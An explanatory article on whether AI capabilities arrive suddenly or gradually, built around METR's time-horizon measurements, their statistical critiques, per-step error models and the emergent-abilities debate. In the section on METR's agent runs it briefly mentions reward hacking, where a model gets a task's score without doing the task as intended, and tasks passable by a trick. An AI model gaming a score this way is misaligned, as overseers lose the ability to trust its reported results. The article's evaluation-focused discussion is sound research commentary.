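# Sudden or gradual: what METR's task suites show about how AI capabilities grow

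## What a sudden gain would be, and how METR measures task performance

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI agents do computer tasks. An AI agent is a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, running inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and tracks the length of task that agents can complete with a success rate of about 50%. Its chart of the results, one of the best-known pictures of AI progress, bears on a long-running dispute over whether AI abilities grow gradually, so that each model is a fair guide to the next, or sometimes arrive all at once. Forecasters and the people who oversee AI developers would plan differently in the two cases.

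The dispute is hard to settle partly because the same history can look abrupt on one scale and smooth on another. In measurements METR published in January 2026, GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tasks of 60 minutes, GPT-5 tasks of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 tasks of 320 minutes. On a linear chart, GPT-4 is near zero and the last two models are far above it. On a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same height, the four points lie close to a straight line.

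Neither chart is clearly the right one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra warmth. He thinks AI capability has no such scale. Human time is a unit everyone understands, but it does not solve this problem. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI systems than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Calling a gain sudden therefore means little without specifying a quantity and a scale.

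### Four meanings of "sudden"

A threshold effect is a large change in an outcome that follows from a small change in an underlying quantity. One of METR's tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of 30 times the original speed. Suppose the task is graded only as pass or fail, and four successive models reach speed-ups of 10, 20, 29 and 31 times. Only the last model passes, though its improvement over the previous model is the smallest in the series.

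Other claims about sudden gains concern a trend over many models. A level jump is a one-off rise above the earlier trend, after which growth continues at the old rate. A change of speed is a lasting change in the rate of growth, without a jump in level. The table gives invented figures for the length of task, in hours, that the best system can complete.

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
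|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling every six months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Threefold level jump at 12 months | 1 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Change of speed at 12 months, to doubling every three months | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

On a logarithmic chart, the level jump appears as two parallel lines with a gap between them, and the change of speed appears as a single line with a bend. At 24 months, where the table ends, the level jump has led to 48 hours and the change of speed to 64. METR puts the usual error of its measurements at about a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could distinguish the two histories from that reading alone. A year later, they would have reached 192 and 1,024 hours.

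A jump and a change in slope can also occur together. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a November 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), discusses recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Mowshowitz conceded that Anthropic's public models, taken alone, fit a step change at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, but argued that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. These data were scores on a capability index, not task lengths, but the ambiguity is the same.

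Finally, steady exponential growth can feel sudden. Suppose the length of task that agents can complete starts at one minute and doubles every six months. After four years it reaches 256 minutes. Over the next six months it grows by another 256 minutes, more than it grew in the previous four years. Someone whose tasks each take a day would see agents fail at them for years and then begin to succeed within months, even though the growth rate stayed the same.

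Public alarm is therefore weak evidence of a break in the trend. In late February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a mood that had gone from feverish to panicked over METR's latest results. METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice its estimate for the previous leader, a model only two months older. But the journalist Timothy B. Lee pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. With an interval that wide, the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

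Some writers describe fast gains in AI as phase transitions. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a system when some quantity passes a critical value. For example, water at sea-level pressure is liquid at 99 degrees Celsius and boils at 100. Physicists can name the quantity they vary, the value at which the change happens and the property that changes. In theory, the change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In discussions of AI, people often use the term for any steep part of a curve, without identifying a critical value or agreeing on what the horizontal axis should measure. A threshold effect is closest to the physical sense, though in the trading program example the sharpness comes entirely from the pass mark.

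### The tasks

METR chose task length as its scale because of how agents fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps, and that the time human experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

METR's original measurements, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used three task suites, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic scoring. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023, which fail at everything longer than a minute. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software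 Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its tasks run from one minute to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to work out conversion rules from examples and write a script that converts data from one format to another. RE-Bench adds seven hard problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours.

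In January 2026 METR replaced this collection with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 tasks. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks an agent could easily pass by a trick. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

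### How METR obtains human times

Human time is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. To measure it, METR hires professionals, who average about five years of experience, and times them as they attempt the tasks. They work in the same environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR pays them bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks, and each RE-Bench task counts as eight hours by convention.

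METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Leaving out failed attempts matters because only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. When someone gives up after six hours, that is also evidence of how long the task takes, and counting it would lengthen the measured times.

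The people METR times also start each task without prior context, which makes them slow. On a small set of problems from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. A task that METR rates at two hours would take a new hire or freelancer about that long, but may take minutes for someone who knows the project.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR bases its results on an exceedingly small and biased sample of people. This is a serious objection to reading any single figure as a fact about human work, but a weaker one to the trend. A bias that multiplies every human time by the same factor raises or lowers every system's result by that factor, so it can't create or hide a jump. An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can create a jump or hide one.

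Such an error is possible because some measurements are missing. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task, and that it had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for those. The gaps are worst among long tasks, where METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Expert judgement therefore sets most of the scale in the range that distinguishes the newest systems from each other. If experts estimate 16 hours for a group of tasks that a timed person would finish in eight, the first system to solve them will appear to have leapt ahead. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised a similar worry that METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025 if the estimates for long tasks are systematically off.

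### How METR runs and scores the agents

To test an AI model, METR connects it to a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line and returns the result of each action to it. METR tries scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the chosen set-up on the larger test set. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task gets six independent runs, with limits on time and on the amount of text the model may process. A program scores the result. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the model gets the score without doing the task as intended.

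Every run counts as either a success or a failure. When a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which is either the target that the timed people were trying to reach or, for RE-Bench, the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Partial progress below the mark counts as zero, which Kwa and colleagues say particularly affects hard tasks such as those in RE-Bench. This scoring produces threshold effects on individual tasks. Across a whole suite, most of these effects should combine into a gradual rise because models start passing different tasks at different points, but a group of similar tasks that models started passing together would still appear as a jump.

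### The 50% time horizon

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which the curve crosses one half. GPT-5's 50% time horizon on TH1.1 is 214 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 117 to 480. This means GPT-5 is as likely to fail as to succeed on a task from the suite that takes a person about three and a half hours. METR's earlier suite gave 138 minutes for the same model. Both figures are estimates that depend on the set of tasks used.

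A model that succeeds half the time overall may still always succeed or always fail on a particular task. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds on every run for about a third of the tasks, fails on every run for another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A user who cares about one particular task may therefore see no gradual progress on it as models improve. The 80% time horizon is measured the same way as the 50% horizon but at an 80% success rate, and in the 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter.

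A 50% time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because many people could share them out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

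The horizon also covers only some kinds of intellectual work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a checkable result. Ordinary jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In February, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. The two figures come from different models and different ways of judging success, so they can't be compared exactly, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that METR's hours are not equivalent to hours of a researcher's week.

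### METR's own list of limitations

In January 2026 METR published a list of the method's limitations, written by one of the main contributors to the 2025 paper. Much of it concerns precision. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the writer said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because a suite that happens to be easy raises every model's estimate, but the writer still considers it pointless to argue over whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one.

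Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent must operate a computer by looking at the screen. In one set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success at it, although price should rise with the hours involved. The writer had no explanation for that result.

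Test designers mostly write tasks that current models cannot do but may manage within one or two years. Models could easily start solving these tasks in quick succession, and the share solved would then rise steeply, as much because of how the tasks were chosen as because of the models. Developers can also train on anything that a program can grade, so models may do better on tasks graded this way than on others.

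According to the list, a model's time horizon does not mean that people can delegate tasks of that length to it. Some work is worth delegating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR cannot measure horizons at 99% because that would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with almost no scoring errors. Horizons of months or years raise another difficulty, because people mostly collaborate on work of that length, and no task in METR's suite involves an agent interacting with a person.

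The writer still defends the long-run slope. Horizons range over several orders of magnitude, so the rate of improvement can be estimated even when every single point is uncertain. That defence is reasonable, but the method is weakest for jumps in level, because a jump rests on one or two models, usually the newest, which METR measures worst. Cotra, who works at METR, made the same point about Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Very long tasks are few, the times humans need for them are more often guesses, and the suite can hardly distinguish between systems at that level.

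By then the suite was close to its ceiling, where it has too few hard tasks to tell strong systems apart. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called TH1.1 nearly saturated, and from May METR's chart carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026, METR responded with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of that work calls for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems, and the models produced no tests that METR's staff considered useful.

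## How steady gains per step can make success on long tasks appear abruptly

The threshold effect in METR's trading-program task comes from a pass mark that someone chose. A long task can have the same effect without a pass mark, because one mistake among many steps may ruin the result. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent completes each one with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the whole task is pⁿ. If the agent's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from about 8% to about 61%.

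| Success rate per step (p) | Success on a 50-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.98 | 36% | 34 steps |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.995 | 78% | 138 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 693 steps |

The right-hand column gives the task length, in steps, at which pⁿ equals one half, or ln 0.5 / ln p. When mistakes are rare, this is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. For example, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the length from 69 steps to 138. If developers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the length grows steadily and exponentially, even while success on the 50-step task rises sharply. METR's 50% time horizon is also a task length at which the success rate is one half, but it is measured in human time instead of steps.

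When success on a task is plotted against p, the rise is sharper for longer tasks. Success on a 50-step task goes from 20% to 80% as p rises from 0.968 to 0.996, and on a 500-step task as p rises from 0.9968 to 0.9996. When success is plotted against time, the rise starts later for longer tasks but is almost equally steep. Going from 20% to 80% always takes about a sevenfold cut in the error rate per step, or just under three halvings. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, and at that rate the rise takes about 19 months for either task. Someone who tests every new model would therefore see several intermediate scores, while someone who tests once every two years could see a jump from failure to success.

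### Lengthening a task without making its steps harder

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same formula and used it to argue that tests made of short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress, because the length of task a model can complete may still grow exponentially while gains in accuracy per step shrink. They then built a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The researchers could make this task as long as they liked without changing the individual steps, which isn't possible with METR's tasks.

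In one experiment, openly available models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant 99% success rate per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models kept going for more turns than smaller ones with equally good first-step scores, a difference that a single-step test would not have shown.

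With reasoning now allowed, the researchers searched for the largest number of words each of the strongest models of 2025 could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The maximum was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. If every step carried the same risk, Gemini's success rate per step would be 99.81% and GPT-5's would be 99.99%. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point per step would then produce an 18-fold difference in maximum length.

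Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the risk per step was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the text. Planted errors lowered it further. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more mistakes when its history contains mistakes. Larger models lost less accuracy on long text but were still sensitive to planted errors, while Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were not. Self-conditioning can't explain a first mistake, which is enough to fail the task under strict scoring. It matters more in ordinary work, where an agent can often repair a mistake if it doesn't lead to others.

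Reasoning also produced a single large gain in this experiment, rather than a series of small ones. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete even four steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, completed more than 100. At the 80% pass mark, this implies that the error rate per step fell from more than 5% to about 0.2%. The formula describes how small gains per step become large gains in task length, but not whether the gains per step arrive steadily.

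Some models' success also does not decline with task length as the formula predicts. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a controlled study of 10,664 runs that tested each model on versions of the same task at several lengths. A geometric curve, where every added step multiplies success by the same factor, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the exceptions, strong models kept near-perfect accuracy up to some critical length and then failed. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. Where accuracy dropped suddenly, good results at short lengths did little to predict where failure would begin, and a modest increase in the critical length could take a model from failing a given task to completing it.

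### The half-life model

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the same arithmetic to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Under this model, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model doesn't need a definition of a step, because a 60-minute task carries the same total risk of failure as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

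Under Ord's model, an agent's 80% time horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of its 50% horizon. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that agents would reach a given task length at 80% reliability about a year after they reached it at 50%, and at 99% about four years after. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32, given the noise. His curves fit METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number per AI model instead of two, though he compared them by eye and called for a formal test.

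Human success rates did not fit the constant-failure-rate model. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. A constant failure rate would then imply about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that the data combine people of different ability, which by itself makes success rates fall more slowly on long tasks.

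*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, June 2026) provides a test on other material. The study covered 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. It measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest solutions after each problem's publication. For each system, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by human time into six groups and fitted an exponential curve to the groups' average success rates. The median fit was good, with an R² of 0.92 (1 would be perfect). The fit was nearly perfect for GPT-5.4 (0.994) but poor for GPT-5.1 (0.47), and they had no clear explanation for the difference.

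Holmes and Schmitt also fitted METR's logistic curve, which hardly changed the 50% horizons. GPT-5.4's was 4.07 hours on the exponential curve and 4.28 on the logistic. The study is weaker evidence about why the systems fail. Six points are too few to distinguish well between curve shapes, and the fits left out groups in which a system solved nothing, where success may have fallen faster than the curve. Holmes and Schmitt also point out that a Project Euler problem often depends on one mathematical insight, after which little work remains. Even if the curve fits, a long chain of equally risky steps describes such a problem poorly.

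### Why 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts

The half-life model did much worse with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that on METR's old suite, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, no better than older models'. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was thus 0.09 instead of 0.32. Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, but the ratios that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025, between 0.17 and 0.25, were already too low for a constant failure rate.

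A low ratio should make progress look more gradual. It means that success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so success at any fixed length should also rise slowly as the horizon grows. If later models had the same curve as Opus 4.5, only shifted towards longer tasks, the horizon would have to double almost seven times for average success at a given length to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with just under three times under a constant failure rate.

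Part of the gap comes from METR's curve-fitting. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. METR (2026) measured the effect by counting every Claude Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2. METR also found that a term in its fitting formula had made all its curves slightly too shallow, and it corrected this in March 2026, after publishing the Opus 4.5 figures.

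Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans also lower the 80% horizon. If METR lists a four-hour task as one hour, a model's failure on it counts as a failure on a one-hour task. METR estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for such noise might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though the analyst couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

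Another likely cause is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each of two kinds of task, with a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones, and that half the tasks at every length are of each kind. Its overall success rate is then 80% at 40 minutes and 50% at about three hours, so the first length is 0.22 times the second. The hard tasks lower the average quickly as tasks get longer, and the easy ones then slow its fall. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

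In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), the statistician Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's results with a model in which each task has its own difficulty as well as a length. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), the 80% horizon in this model differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a typical task of a given length or the average over all tasks of that length. The Project Euler results also fit this explanation. Those problems are all of one kind, and for the three strongest models the 80% horizon was between about a quarter and a half of the 50% horizon, much closer to Ord's 0.32 than to 0.09.

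Agents might also become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, for example because they find and repair their errors. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that adds a number k to describe how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to withdraw his hypothesis in February 2026, when he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

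Even the revised model does not account for Opus 4.5. Values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 imply ratios between 0.15 and 0.28, and Ord said he was puzzled that Opus 4.5's k was no lower than that of other agents. Hamilton also found that the Weibull curve fit no better than METR's logistic curve, as each was the better fit for seven models. Their estimates still differ widely at high reliability, where the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

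Around the end of April 2026, a declining failure rate looked like the better explanation, but the curves alone could not establish it. Zhao proves that any logistic curve of METR's kind whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or from tasks on which the failure rate rises. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is 0.09, well below a quarter. Measuring the curve more precisely would not show which explanation is right, because they all predict exactly the same curve.

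Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the failure rate changes during the task, which the curve alone cannot. If the rate is constant, two successes at an hour of the task are exactly as likely as one success at two hours of it. The curve for succeeding in both of two runs should then be the single-run curve shifted by one doubling in task length. The shift should be larger if failure rates fall during a task and smaller if they rise. In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose shift was clearly larger than one doubling. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the shift was clearly smaller, even when he compared only runs that METR had started at different times, to exclude faults shared by a batch.

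On TH1.1, the evidence was mixed. The shift was clearly smaller than one doubling for three of the five strong models that allowed a comparison across batches. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, it was not clearly smaller for any of ten models. His paper is a preprint by a single author, who discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code, and its conclusions rest on assumptions that cannot be verified with METR's data. A small shift could also occur because difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. Still, the results are evidence against recovery within a task as the main reason for low 80% horizons, and differences between tasks remain the more plausible reason.

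Failures can also be correlated within a single attempt. An agent that misreads the instructions may get most steps wrong, while one that understands them makes hardly any errors. On a 50-step task where agents get 98% of steps right on average, 36% of attempts succeed if errors are independent. If instead nine attempts in ten have a 99.9% chance of getting each step right and the tenth has an 81% chance, the average is still 98%, but 86% of attempts succeed. Average accuracy per step is therefore not enough to predict success on the whole task, which limits its use as an early warning.

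### Whether partial credit would have given warning

All-or-nothing scoring hides most early progress on long tasks. An agent that gets 90% of steps right completes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, so a tester who makes ten attempts will almost certainly see no successes. The same agent completes an average of 9 steps before its first mistake. At 95% per step the average is 17 or 18, and at 98% it is 31. A tester who tracked this average would see the agent getting further through the task well before it reached the end. The dispute over emergent abilities, which seem to appear without warning in larger models, is partly about the same choice of score.

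Partial credit can show progress on a long task before a model is able to finish it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average. Claude Mythos Preview then completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later saved version of the model did so in 6 of 10 in May. If only complete runs had been counted, Mythos Preview's success would have looked sudden.

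If the steps are about equally hard and an attempt ends at its first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.3% per step, which would give a complete run in roughly one attempt in five. Mythos Preview's 3 complete runs in 10 attempts correspond to 96.3% per step, and the newer checkpoint's 6 in 10 to 98.4%. An evaluator who did this calculation before April would have expected complete runs soon. The later rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement, because with ten attempts each, the 95% intervals for the completion rates run from 7% to 65% and from 26% to 88%.

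But the average would also be 16 if every attempt had stopped at the same hard step in the middle. We couldn't then use the average to predict when a model would get past that step, and a model that did might go straight to the end. It is therefore useful to record where each attempt stopped. If the stopping points are spread along the sequence, that suggests gradual improvement, but if they cluster at one step, a jump is possible.

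METR's own suite also misses partial progress, because it scores it as zero. On one of its RE-Bench research problems, Claude Opus 4.5 never passed and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every time. On three others, pass rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. METR found that leaving out the public tasks, which include RE-Bench, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. The graded scores behind these passes and failures would help show whether Opus 4.6 improved a lot on these problems or improved slightly and crossed several pass marks at once.

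Partial credit works less well once agents rarely make mistakes. A tester needs several thousand graded steps from each model to distinguish an error rate of 1% per step from one of 0.5%. On a short test, both models would look almost perfect, although one can complete tasks twice as long as the other.

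## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models are trained and scaled

The dispute over emergent abilities is older than METR's chart. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing and larger ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On their charts, performance stays near chance up to a certain amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and then climbs steeply, which they described as a phase transition.

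One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. The size at which an ability appeared therefore depended on the model family as well as the ability. Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which used the same basic design but about eight times the training compute, later did better than chance.

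### The metric critique

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern. On six of the tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the correct answers rose with size, even while their scores stayed flat. But the researchers thought this explanation was incomplete, because some of the jumps were on classification tasks, where a model can't lose credit for a partly correct answer.

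Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the suspicion testable in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). A model's loss is high when it gives little probability to the correct next token (a word, part of a word or a digit). Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, and Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that it equals (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then e^(−loss), and a score that requires several correct tokens in a row behaves like the all-or-nothing tasks described earlier.

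Suppose four successive models have per-digit losses of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on sums with five-digit answers. They get the whole answer right 2%, 14%, 37% and 61% of the time, so the ability seems to appear from almost nothing. But the average number of wrong digits falls gradually, from 2.8 to 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even when the answer is a single token. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 30% to 34% to 38% while the most likely wrong option stays at 36%, its answer changes from wrong to right at the last step. A continuous measure such as the Brier score, based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, would change at both steps.

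In their main experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, the ability appeared suddenly in the larger models. When they rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the improvement was gradual. They also generated many more test problems and found that even the smallest model succeeded more often than chance.

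They found the same pattern in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. When they scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score instead of multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared. They also warned that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, score and model family that a few could look emergent by chance.

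The arithmetic experiment is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the experiment can't show whether progress between those two sizes was gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues also state that language models may have real emergent abilities, and that their claim is only about some of the abilities previously reported as emergent.

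### Abilities that stay abrupt under continuous scores

On some tests, changing how answers are scored does not remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) took models saved at different points in training and tested them on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Both the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score began to improve only after the model's loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found a threshold on MMLU under a probability-based score, and another on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

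Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute sudden jumps in scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, to models learning the multiple-choice format. A model's knowledge could grow steadily for a long time without affecting its score, which would then jump when the model learned the format.

Other thresholds come from a network's structure. Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, and offers this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. Scoring the problem differently would not let a model with too few layers solve it. But users can sometimes get around a limit without a larger model. The *International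 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step.

Even when partial credit shows steady progress, a jump in outcomes can matter, because a customer needs a program that runs and an attacker needs an exploit that works. Snell and colleagues argue that such jumps can matter for many practical and policy decisions, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a model depends on what people care about.

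### Induction heads and grokking

Some researchers have saved copies of a network throughout its training and looked for the components behind a new ability, because comparing finished models can't show what changed inside them.

Induction heads are the best-known example. An attention head is a part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If a text has already mentioned Maria Keller, the head makes "Keller" more likely the next time "Maria" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scored individual heads on this behaviour during training and found that they acquired it in one short window. The overall loss curve had a visible bump in the same window, except in models with only one layer. The loss averages over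 many thousands of tokens, so most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would barely affect it. A visible bump therefore suggests a change that affected many predictions.

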